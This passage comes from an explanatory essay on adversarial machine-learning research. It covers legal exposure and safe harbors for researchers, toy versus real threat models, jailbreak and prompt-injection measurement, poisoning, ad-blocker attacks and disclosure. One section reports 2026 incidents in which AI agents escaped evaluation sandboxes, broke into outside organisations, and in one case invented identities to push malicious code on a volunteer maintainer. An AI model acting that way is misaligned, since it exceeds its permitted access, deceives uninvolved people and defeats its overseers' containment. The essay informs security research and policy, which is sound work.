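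Some interviewees had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had found flaws and kept them secret because they feared legal trouble. One said a stranger had offered a large sum for a collection of such flaws, but the researcher didn't sell it. Even weak legal threats took time and money to deal with, though some companies backed down as soon as a lawyer replied. One interviewee warned that a university's lawyers are there to protect the university, whose interests may differ from the researcher's. The interviews show how legal risk changes what people study, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies sue.

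Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024, and none of the seven AI companies offered researchers comprehensive protection. Several promised not to take action against people who reported traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. These promises usually didn't cover someone who made a model produce hate speech or ignore its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, although the limits remained unclear.

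Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts to suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely imitate copyrighted pictures was suspended several times without explanation. Each time, he lost the unused part of his subscription. The company blocked credit cards and email addresses, so he couldn't easily open a new account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

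This evidence is limited because Longpre et al. drew on their own experience and that of colleagues, and withheld the details of most suspensions to protect people's identities. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But a researcher can't plan a long study by hoping that a company won't enforce its terms, especially if she needs the same account for the rest of her work.

### What a safe harbor would promise

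Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to penalize research that follows stated rules. In the legal part, a company would treat such research as authorized under the CFAA, waive any terms that forbid it, and promise not to sue over it. In the technical part, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it, and delete their copies.

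Criminals might claim to be researchers to get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which she would have to justify afterwards. Someone who used a flaw to steal data would have broken the rules and would not be protected. Judging conduct afterwards works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide about a suspicious account while the queries are still arriving. They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or that the company offer an independent appeal. With advance approval, however, a company might accept only a few friendly partners.

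A company can't waive criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images, even for a safety test. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide clear guidance on such tests, and legal protection where appropriate.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and programmes that accept reports about more than traditional security problems and offer safe harbors to the people who send them. It also called for a way to pass reports on to other companies. Sharing reports matters for AI because a request that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, while a conventional software bug usually affects only products that share the faulty code.

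In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard text for part of this idea, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its own terms, and supports the researcher if somebody else sues. According to CyberScoop, the framework covers research into AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it goes further than the Justice Department's policy.

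The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If an airline builds its chatbot on another company's model, the airline can allow tests of the chatbot, but it can't stop the model's developer from enforcing its own terms. HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any adopters. It lists Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among the company's customers, but customers have to adopt the framework separately.

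### State laws on AI developers

State legislatures have regulated AI developers without protecting the people who test their products. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills impose requirements on large developers, such as planning for catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None of them makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor.

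Disclose.io infers that the bills will have an indirect effect, because a developer that has to show how it reduces the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even from someone testing her own network. Developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. The bills also describe disasters far larger than any ordinary test could cause. California's law, for example, concerns more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

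Connecticut's wording is the most helpful to researchers. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, or access beyond what was authorized, that impairs data or a system, so a test with the owner's permission isn't an attack. But the law doesn't prevent a developer from blocking the tester.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to try to access a program or data on a computer when one knows the access is unauthorised. The Act has no defence for good-faith research. In 2026 four members of the House of Lords from different parties and groups proposed an amendment that would require the government to report within a year on whether researchers need one. Two committee sittings in early September ended without reaching it, according to *Policy Pulse*. Even if Parliament accepted the amendment, it would require only a report and would not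 itself give researchers any new protection.

In the European Union, whether a particular test is legal depends mostly on national law. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" where the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires every member state to appoint a body to coordinate reports of security flaws, and its preamble encourages states to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers.

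Latvia's draft rules show how hard it is to write a good exemption. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence proposed to let people look for flaws in important organisations' systems. The August issue of *Policy Pulse* criticises the draft because protection would depend on whether the test put the system at risk, whatever the researcher intended. A careful researcher could lose her protection because a fragile server crashed. The ministry's approach does give more security to hospitals or power companies, which would bear the damage from clumsy tests. *Policy Pulse* would instead presume that a researcher acted in good faith, and protect her, unless someone showed otherwise. The draft also left Latvia's criminal law unchanged, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

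### Querying a hosted model against its terms

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a company's language model leaks its width, as OpenAI's did, and the company's terms forbid reverse engineering. She pays for an account and sends ordinary queries. Since *Van Buren*, she probably isn't committing a federal crime, because she only receives answers any customer could get. The Justice Department's policy gives her some further reassurance. But she is breaking her contract, so the company can close the account and might sue her.

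Her position gets much worse if she continues after the company tells her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had collected data through Facebook users' accounts with their permission. Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP address, but the company got around the block. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the company's access after the letter was unauthorized. A researcher who opens new accounts under false names after a ban could face the same argument. A false identity can also lead to accusations of fraud, as Pisaniello and colleagues note.

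Carlini's team avoided most of these risks by extracting parameters only from OpenAI's models, for which it had permission. A researcher who can't get permission can at least use her real name, send few queries and stop when the company asks her to.

### Altering signs to test one's own car

A researcher who owns a car can authorise tests of it. When its camera photographs a sticker on a stop sign, nobody has bypassed a technical barrier, and the car's software still works. Under Siva Kumar and colleagues' reasoning about evasion, this shouldn't violate the CFAA, although they were writing about online services. If she also wants to take the car's software apart, she may have to circumvent the manufacturer's protection, and will need to meet the conditions of the copyright exemption for security research. If the car is rented, she also needs the owner's permission.

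The signs are a bigger legal problem than the car. A stop sign on a public road belongs to a public authority, and altering it is an offence in many places. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids defacing official traffic signs or attaching anything to them without lawful authority. It also forbids displaying an imitation of one in view of a highway, which could apply to a pattern that cars detect as a stop sign, even if most people would take it for street art.

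Other drivers are also at risk, because their cars may miss the altered sign or brake for the fake one. The researcher can solve both problems by putting up her own printed signs on private land closed to other traffic. She then loses some realistic conditions, such as dense traffic and unfamiliar backgrounds, but she can still vary the distance, angle and light.

### Placing data where others will train on it

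Poisoning is the hardest of these tests to do legally. Suppose a researcher buys an expired domain that appears in a public image dataset, and serves altered pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset. She owns the domain and hasn't broken into anything, so she probably isn't violating the access provision of the CFAA. The damage provision is more worrying, because Siva Kumar and colleagues consider poisoning a likely violation of it. However, they were considering an attacker who sends bad data to a company's system. Here the victims' programs fetch the data themselves, and it isn't clear whether a court would decide that the researcher transmitted it.

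A researcher's good motive wouldn't necessarily help her. If she means to corrupt strangers' models, she intends the damage, even if she only wants to publish a paper about it. She would also struggle to claim the Justice Department's protection, which requires her to design the research to avoid harm. She can't ask for consent because she doesn't know who will download the data, and she can't get the data back once they have it.

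Carlini and colleagues tested each step of the attack separately, so they could measure the danger without causing it. They bought expired domains but returned only error messages from them, and they poisoned only their own model.

### When a test reaches somebody else's systems

A company that authorises tests of its own AI can't authorise tests of anyone else's systems. This became a serious problem in 2026, when AI agents acted against outside organisations during what were meant to be controlled tests of their hacking skills. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped their test environments and accessed working systems at three organisations.

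Government testers had similar trouble in late July. Agents in evaluations at Britain's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems, in 10 of 122 runs, *Policy Pulse* reports. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer who maintains open-source software to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute stopped the activity in about an hour. The volunteer had never agreed to take part in a test, and it isn't clear who has to inform people in his position, according to *Policy Pulse*.

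*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that lawyers disagree about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to break-ins by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the OpenAI incident would read like a confession if they said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent". But prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at the companies had told the agents to attack outsiders. Bailey said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current law.

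Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that this defence gets weaker with each incident. After several, a company can no longer say it didn't know its agents might do this. But a company can know that agents sometimes escape and still not know that one is inside a particular company's network. Victims could also sue, for example for negligence. They would then have to show that the company hadn't taken reasonable care, but not that it intended a break-in.

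The law is clearer for researchers who direct an agent themselves. In August 2026 the appeals court that had decided the Facebook case ruled on a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser contains an AI agent. According to *Policy Pulse*, the court held that when a user directs the agent to act on a website, the user is the one who accesses the site under the CFAA. Someone who tells an agent to scan a network therefore needs the same permission as someone who scans it by hand.

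*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, November 2026) blames the incidents on a failure to take basic precautions when testing AI on internet-connected systems. McKinney and Python add that developers discovered most of the break-ins long afterwards because they weren't monitoring the agents properly. EFF argues that longstanding security practices could have prevented the breaches. This is plausible, since an agent with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger's server. But developers also have to check that the isolation works, because these agents are good at finding gaps in it.

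Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. It now requires external testers to use a hardened environment, with no internet access by default, when they run models with reduced safeguards. It has also added a classifier meant to block an agent's escape attempts before they take effect. These measures make tests safer, but the lack of internet access makes them less realistic because testers can't see how an agent would behave on real websites.

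## When is a toy model the better thing to study?

Studying a toy model gives up far more realism than testing an AI agent without internet access. In return, the researcher can see every part of the model, repeat each experiment and check whether one defence is better than another. Toy models are most useful for learning why attacks work or how to stop them, and least useful for finding out whether a particular product is safe.

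Rando and colleagues defend toy problems by arguing that the attacks on large language models that replaced them are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the pixel problem, which nobody has solved either. They warn that another ten years of work may produce little progress. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar view independently at about the same time.

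### What counts as a successful attack

In the pixel problem, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label and no colour value has changed by more than 8 levels. A computer can check both conditions. A jailbreak is a text that makes a language model produce harmful content despite its safeguards, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people who read the output may be unsure, since, as Rando and colleagues point out, most readers can't tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work.

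Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on the input. Attacks on image classifiers needed one because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has changed the correct answer. A model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user writes, so researchers usually allow any input. But then worthless attacks count as successes. For example, someone who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output without finding a new weakness.

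Machine unlearning used to be a clear problem. It meant removing the influence of one training example, such as a single photograph, so that the result was indistinguishable from a model trained without it. With a small model, a researcher can check this by training a second model without the example and comparing the two. Developers of language models now want to remove whole topics, such as bioweapons or the Harry Potter books. Nobody can say exactly how much virology has to be removed to eliminate a model's knowledge of bioweapons, and training a second model for comparison is expensive. A model may also still contain information that it doesn't produce, as the attacks on ChatGPT showed.

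### Searching for the worst case

A defence is only as good as its result against the best attack, so researchers need a way to find strong attacks. Schwinn and colleagues write the worst case for an input x as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x).

Here f is the model, C(x) contains every altered version of x that the rules allow, and d measures how much the output changes. Computing the worst case, δ*, exactly is usually impractical, but an attack gives a lower bound on it, and a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the model, gives an upper bound.

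Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly. An attack within the limit fools it on 40 of them, and a certificate proves that no allowed change can fool it on 45 others. So the classifier is robust on 45 to 60 of the pictures, and a better attack or a better proof would narrow the range. In practice the range is often wide, and most certificates either don't work for large datasets or take a lot of extra computation.

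For language models, both ends of the range are much weaker. Without a limit on the input, there is no set C(x) to prove anything about, and gradients are less useful for words than for pixels. Prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send the attacker's email, and a researcher can easily check whether it succeeded. It is still hard to study because the agent may read several documents and use several tools first, and she often can't see those steps. Most attackers therefore write their instructions by hand, and developers mainly train models to resist attacks they already know. Rando and colleagues claim that people find better attacks than programs do, but their comparison dates from 2024, and automated methods may have improved since.

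Toy problems also make it easier to notice a bad experiment. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, because he can swap the image for a different one. If a defence seems to survive this attacker, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual work. A failed attack may therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker was unskilled.

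*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. This is embarrassing for a field with such simple rules, but their simplicity is also why other people could refute the claims.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and a defence can benefit from the judge's mistakes. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers, of which the judge would flag 80. A company adds a filter based on a similar model, and the filter blocks the same 80. The judge labels the remaining 20 harmless, so the defence gets a perfect score while a fifth of the harmful answers reach the user.

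Some benchmarks also combine different harms into one number. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests that count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor score may then reflect a developer's choice and have little to do with attacks. They recommend measuring each kind of harm separately and doing more of the work on open models, because silent updates to commercial ones can make results impossible to repeat.

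### Two reasons to write a paper

Rando and colleagues see at least two good reasons to study attacks: to find real-world security problems, and to understand the science behind them. They want researchers to state which reason applies and readers to judge the work by it. An attack on a product can be valuable without a precise measure of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems. For example, a problem for language models might allow the attacker only to add a prefix of fixed length, or to edit a sentence within set limits.

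Carlini took the scientific argument further in the slides for his talk on attacking real systems, *Attacks that matter* (2021), writing that he didn't care whether a defence was robust, as long as people learned something new.

Catherine Olsson drew a related distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). Nobody knows how to build an image classifier that small changes to an image can't fool, and this is an unsolved research problem even if no criminal ever makes such a change. A real-world threat model also needs an attacker who would gain from the attack and has no easier way to get the same result. Olsson thought experts usually understood this distinction but journalists and policymakers often missed it. She based it on an essay by Abram Demski, which contrasted working on a problem as an intellectual puzzle with working on it as a means to an end.

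Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to real ones. Researchers could have invented a pixel problem for language models, but most chose to study attackers who can write anything. This description is fair, and studying real attackers has had practical results. Google added protections to Gemini after researchers attacked it through calendar invitations, and this didn't require a formal definition of prompt injection. But studying real attackers doesn't help a researcher tell which of two defences is better.

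Others think jailbreaks are the simpler problem, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier has to recognise guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into several harmless questions and combine the answers. A model that refused all of those questions would be of little use to a chemistry student.

### Who would make an invisible change?

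Gilmer and colleagues accepted that small changes to pictures were scientifically interesting but doubted that they had much to do with security. More than fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it slightly. Gilmer's team looked for real situations that fit these rules and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

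| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A banned visitor disguises his face from a camera while guards watch |
| Anything with the required content | A spammer sends an advertisement, or a criminal sends working malware |
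| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate's viewers know that the stream is illegal and don't mind if he crops the picture or adds a border. The spammer can design a new picture from scratch, so he has no original to stay close to. Some attackers would prefer changes that are hard to notice, but they can make bigger ones if the subtle ones fail. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no product for which an attacker needed the change to be invisible.

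The most common example in the papers was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) justified it by noting that an attacker may have no access to a car's software but can still change objects along the road. That is reasonable, but Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. A subtle sticker might stay in place longer, but the attacker would have to care enough about this to do much harder work.

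An even simpler method is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they raise the error rate on such pictures. If hardening a classifier raises that rate from 5% to 13%, the attacker needs about 8 attempts on average instead of 20.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part in a separate section. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. An attacker may be able to produce adversarial examples easily on demand but find ordinary mistakes only by luck. He wanted developers to weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expected an attack, much as Raff and colleagues did. In their calculation, one hardened model's extra mistakes were worth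 accepting only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Is the toy problem a necessary first step?

People who study small changes can argue that a model has to withstand them before it can withstand anything worse. If a real attacker can make every small change allowed in the toy problem, then he can make any of those that fool the model. A model that fails the toy test is therefore not secure against him.

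This reasoning works best when an attacker can send any input directly to a model and needs it to make only one mistake. The advertisers who altered pornographic pictures could add any noise they wanted, faint or strong. They could therefore also get past a filter that faint noise can fool, if they found the right noise and nothing else stopped the picture.

For many other systems, R doesn't contain all of S. A malware detector may represent each program as a list of numbers, such as its size and number of sections. A gradient method might find that the detector makes a mistake when the number of sections changes from 3 to 3.4, but no program can have 3.4 sections. The detector then fails the toy test on an input that no attacker could send.

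Passing the toy test also doesn't make a model secure. Gilmer and colleagues examined the best defence for a public dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken that defence under the usual rules, which for this dataset let the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. When they changed only the background, the defence failed on every picture. Drawing one random line across the picture also worked well, taking a median of 6 attempts. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

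Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed the pixel problem as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solving it would help with other problems. By 2018, the best defences worked mostly against the specific changes that the tests measured. This is weak support for the idea that the toy problem is a step towards the real one.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models to resist artificial examples, including some that couldn't occur in reality, and then attacked the models with realistic ones to see whether the training still protected them. This approach would save a great deal of time if it worked, because realistic examples take longer to produce.

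| What the model classifies | Realistic attack | Time per realistic example, compared with an artificial one | Did artificial examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic from hijacked computers | Changes the traffic within technical limits | 7.9 times as long | Yes |
| Text | Replaces words with synonyms | 4.7 times as long | A little |
| Malware | Modifies the program file | 22,650 times as long | No |

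Producing more artificial examples didn't close the gap for text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that artificial examples helped if they changed the model's input in a similar direction to the realistic ones, and by a similar amount. For malware, the direction was different and the changes were much smaller, so artificial examples failed on the task where they would have saved the most work. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from only three tasks, and a developer would need some realistic examples to check whether it applies to another.

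### When other layers protect the model

A model can also fail when tested in isolation without putting the whole system at risk. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers demand far too much of defences and far too little of attacks. Researchers expect a new defence to protect an isolated model almost perfectly, even against an attacker who knows how it works and can send unlimited queries. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely available IBM toolkit either change the model or filter its inputs, and none detects, say, a customer who sends thousands of strange queries.

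Their example of a lenient standard for attacks is a 2023 paper about software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to read a patient's file and hides the request among other requests. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the detector's internal details and at least 30% of the week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. With 30% of the log, the success rate was 70% for the request the attacker wanted to hide and 25% for the covering requests. With the full log, the rates were 77% and 100%.

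A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only 140 requests after seven days. The attacker in the paper can also learn from watching his colleagues, but even fifty doctors who shared everything they saw would know of only about 7,000. Someone in the IT department might have the whole log, but he could probably bypass the detector.

The argument for relying on other layers is strongest when an attacker has to experiment on the target. Facebook, for example, may block him long before he learns anything useful. The argument is weaker when he can prepare elsewhere. Ma and colleagues developed their fake road signs with a public detector, so the car manufacturers had no suspicious queries to notice.

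Rando and colleagues agree that extra layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test defences that are complicated and secret. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. A company that relies on hidden layers may not learn they are weak until somebody gets past them.

### Preparing for attackers who don't exist yet

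The best practical reason to study attackers who are stronger than today's is to start work on defences before they are needed. If cropping and blurring stop working and attackers turn to harder methods, a company that has waited until then will need a defence that researchers haven't found in more than ten years. There is also some evidence that stronger attackers are realistic. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and confirmed that all the attack settings it examined occur in practice.

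Some researchers had future AI systems in mind from early on. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that people could work on in the short term and that was hard enough to need serious research.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) gives a more specific reason. Many plans for making advanced AI safe use one model to help train or check another. For example, a helper may grade the main model's answers, and training then reinforces those with high grades. If the helper gives high grades to certain bad answers, the main model may learn to produce them. This can happen without a human attacker, and training can test far more possibilities than a spammer editing images. Small, precise errors in the helper could therefore matter even if no person looks for them. The article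 also acknowledges that adversarial robustness already gets a lot of attention and that progress has been modest, so it is uncertain how much further work would achieve.

Planning for the worst case justifies assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model, but not that they can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Future attackers will have no more need than today's to keep their changes invisible, and a model that grades answers may receive texts unlike anything in its training data.

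Gilmer and colleagues suggest a toy problem that would be closer to what attackers do. A researcher collects several ways to change a picture without changing what it shows, such as rotating it, blurring it, adding lines or replacing the background. She trains the model on some of these changes and tests it on the others, to imitate an attacker who thinks of a new one. A computer can still score the results because the changed pictures keep their original labels. Random changes do less damage than carefully chosen ones, so the test doesn't measure the worst case. But a defence that fails it would probably also fail against someone who crops a logo or draws a line across a picture.

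## How should a researcher choose a real-world target?

A toy model can't show whether a particular product is safe, so a researcher who wants to find out has to choose a product to study. The choice matters because studying a deployed system can take months, cost money and affect people who never agreed to take part. Carlini has proposed selection criteria in a talk and several essays, and Apruzzese and colleagues have proposed others based on costs. The criteria don't always favour the same target.

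### Three tests for an attack

In his 2021 talk, Carlini judged attacks by whether they involve new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. An attack can pass one test and fail the others. A new way to alter photographs may fool only a toy classifier that nobody has a reason to attack. Running a published attack on a commercial image service tests a real system but may teach the researcher nothing new.

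Carlini suggested content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets, and listed how the first two differ from the usual experiments. An attacker on a content filter can send few queries and knows neither the network nor how the system processes images before classifying them. A malware detector may allow almost no queries, and the attacker doesn't know which features of a file it measures. Limits on how much each number in the input may change are also irrelevant for malware detectors. Carlini argued that studying real systems reveals the limits of researchers' current tools. He encouraged researchers to look for assumptions that are true in practice but that few people have studied.

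Ad blocking was the target that, in his judgment, passed all three tests. But the tests are coarse. A threat model can count as realistic because someone could carry out the attack, even if no attacker would find it worth the effort.

### What would the attacker gain?

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include the costs to both sides. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, 27% didn't mention cost at all. Another 57% tried to measure it, but often left out the time and expertise of the people involved. They recommend estimating costs in this order:

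1. Compare the attacker's benefit with his cost, to judge how likely the attack is.
2. Simulate the attack to find out how much damage it does. The likelihood and the damage together give the risk.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure.

Apruzzese and colleagues sort each quantity only into high and low, but invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose an attack on a forum's spam filter takes $3,000 worth of a specialist's time, and each post that gets through earns the spammer five cents. He needs 60,000 posts to break even. If the forum stops the attack with a simple rule after 1,000 posts, he has earned $50 and lost $2,950 overall. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that attackers won't use a method that the defender can defeat so easily.

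If there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs the forum $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A defence that prevents half of such attacks saves an average of $10,000 a year, so it is worth buying for $5,000 a year but not for $15,000. This calculation doesn't include the attacker's profit. A spammer who earns $50 may drive away users who were worth far more to the forum, so the attacker's profit and the forum's loss need separate estimates.

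A researcher who follows this method would look for attacks that need few resources and do a lot of damage. But outsiders rarely know a company's losses or how quickly it reacts. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time it took to write the attack's code, which a code repository's history can partly reveal. This estimate covers the first attacker's effort. Anyone who downloads the finished code needs much less effort, so publishing an attack can make an unlikely threat likely.

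The method also favours threats that already exist. A company with a limited budget has good reason to start with those, but Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers who know everything and can break any system.

### Ad blocking

Most ad blockers use shared lists of web addresses and pieces of page code typical of advertisements. Publishers and advertising networks change their code to get around the lists, and volunteers update the lists in response. Facebook, for example, has repeatedly scrambled the code that displays the word "Sponsored" without changing how the word looks on screen.

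By 2018 some developers were working on perceptual ad blockers, which examine what a page looks like. They hoped this would end the contest with advertisers, because changing an ad's appearance may annoy readers or break the rules on labelling ads. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) tested whether advertisers could use adversarial examples to evade these blockers too.

In ad blocking, the attackers are mostly legitimate businesses, and the defenders are people who don't want to see ads. Publishers and advertising networks want to show their ads, or at least detect who is blocking them. They obey advertising law and don't want to spoil their own pages. Individual advertisers and people who post on social networks may be less careful, and some could use the ad blocker to harm other users.

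A researcher can realistically assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because an ad blocker runs in the user's browser and anyone can download it. The attacker can study it for weeks, while the ad blocker has to classify each page almost instantly on an ordinary computer.

Tramèr and colleagues also offered ad blocking as a counterexample to Gilmer and colleagues, who had found no product for which an attacker needed an invisible change. An advertising network has to show a particular ad from a current campaign, so it can't keep trying different pictures until one gets past the blocker. It also doesn't want readers to notice any change. The argument is mostly convincing, though an advertiser might accept a faint visible pattern if the ad still sold the product. The attacks worked without a visible pattern.

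The hardest target was a detector that examines a screenshot of the whole page. The publisher controls the page, while the ad network controls only the ad, which it delivers in a separate frame. Neither knows exactly what the other will show, and calculating a new pattern for every combination of page and ad would take far too long.

The team therefore looked for one pattern that would work on almost any page. It collected 200 screenshots of news websites. For each screenshot the detector proposes 10,647 boxes that might contain an ad, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and keeps those above 0.5. The attacker adjusts the pattern to minimise

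sum of max(confidence − (0.5 − κ), 0) over all boxes and all screenshots,

where κ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.1, a box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.5 to the sum, while a box with 0.3 adds nothing. The calculation therefore concentrates on boxes that the detector would keep or nearly keep. If the sum reaches zero, no box has a confidence above 0.4 and the detector finds no ads.

The publisher repeats the finished, nearly transparent pattern across the page and adds a little code so that readers can still click on what is underneath. The pattern is only 20 kilobytes. It hid every ad in 20 test screenshots from websites that the team hadn't used to create it.

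| What the ad blocker examines | Attacker's change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The logo that marks an ad, using a simple image comparison | Adds up to 3 transparent rows or columns of pixels | 100% |
| Individual images on the page (Percival, a public ad blocker) | Moves each colour value by at most 2 of 255 levels | 100% |
| The whole page, attacked by the publisher | Covers the page with a pattern that is 99% transparent | 100% |
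| The whole page, attacked by the advertising network on BBC.com | Moves each colour value in the ad by at most 4 levels | 95% |

Tramèr and colleagues built the whole-page detector themselves to imitate Sentinel, an unreleased project from the developers of the ad blocker Adblock Plus. It missed 6 of 30 ads even without an attack. To make the test fairer, one team member trained the detector and others developed the attacks, without discussing their work. Percival was real software, and the attack on it worked in its own modified browser. Some of the attacks therefore fully meet the "real system" criterion, but the most interesting one, against the whole-page detector, meets it less fully.

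The work more clearly passes the test of new ideas. The whole-page detector uses the entire screenshot to locate ads, so a picture in one place can make it draw a box somewhere else. In one demonstration, a malicious Facebook user posts an altered picture next to another user's harmless post, and the ad blocker hides the harmless post. Browsers normally prevent one party's content from interfering with another's, but an ad blocker has permission to change anything on the page. Testing on single photographs couldn't have revealed this problem.

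Another ad blocker, Ad-Highlighter, followed links labelled "Sponsored" to see whether they led to Facebook's advertising policy. Tramèr and colleagues realised that a user could post a link that other people's ad blockers would click, for example to generate false clicks on an ad. Their attempt failed only because Ad-Highlighter couldn't get past the intermediate page where Facebook checks links.

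Publishers have a real motive to attack ad blockers. About 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites already used fake ads to detect them. However, these tricks relied on page code, and changing page code is easier than calculating a pattern that fools a visual ad blocker. Publishers would have a reason to switch to such patterns only if many people used visual ad blockers.

### Can the owner fix the flaw?

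A researcher may need to wait before writing about a good target. In *Why I attack*, Carlini argues that researchers should ask how patchable a flaw is before they decide when to publish it. A flaw is patchable if the owner can stop its exploitation by changing the system. A bug on a web server is a typical example, because the developers can fix it for every visitor at once. The researcher should tell them privately and give them time to fix it before publishing.

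A way to break a widely used cipher is at the other extreme. People can switch to a new cipher, but anyone who has already copied their encrypted files can still read those copies. Carlini recommends publishing such a flaw quickly, because more people will use the broken system if he waits. He applies the same rule to new schemes for hiding private training data, since nobody can take back a dataset after its release.

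His own cases show that whether a flaw can be patched isn't the only consideration. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system. Combined with a flaw in the university's email program, it could have let him withdraw every student who opened a message. The bugs were simple, but the enrolment system's builders had left and nobody could repair it. He kept the flaw secret for four years. Students had to use the system whether or not they knew about the danger, and no other university was likely to adopt it, so publishing the flaw would have helped only attackers.

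The decision to publish also depends on whether the people at risk can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. If they can, and the owner can't help them, the case for publishing at once is strong. If neither can do anything, not publishing may be safer. OpenAI could change its service, so Carlini's teams gave it time to do so before publishing.

Ad blockers fall between the extremes. A developer can retrain the detector to resist a published pattern, but the underlying weakness remains, so a website publisher can download the new version and calculate a new pattern.

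### Glaze

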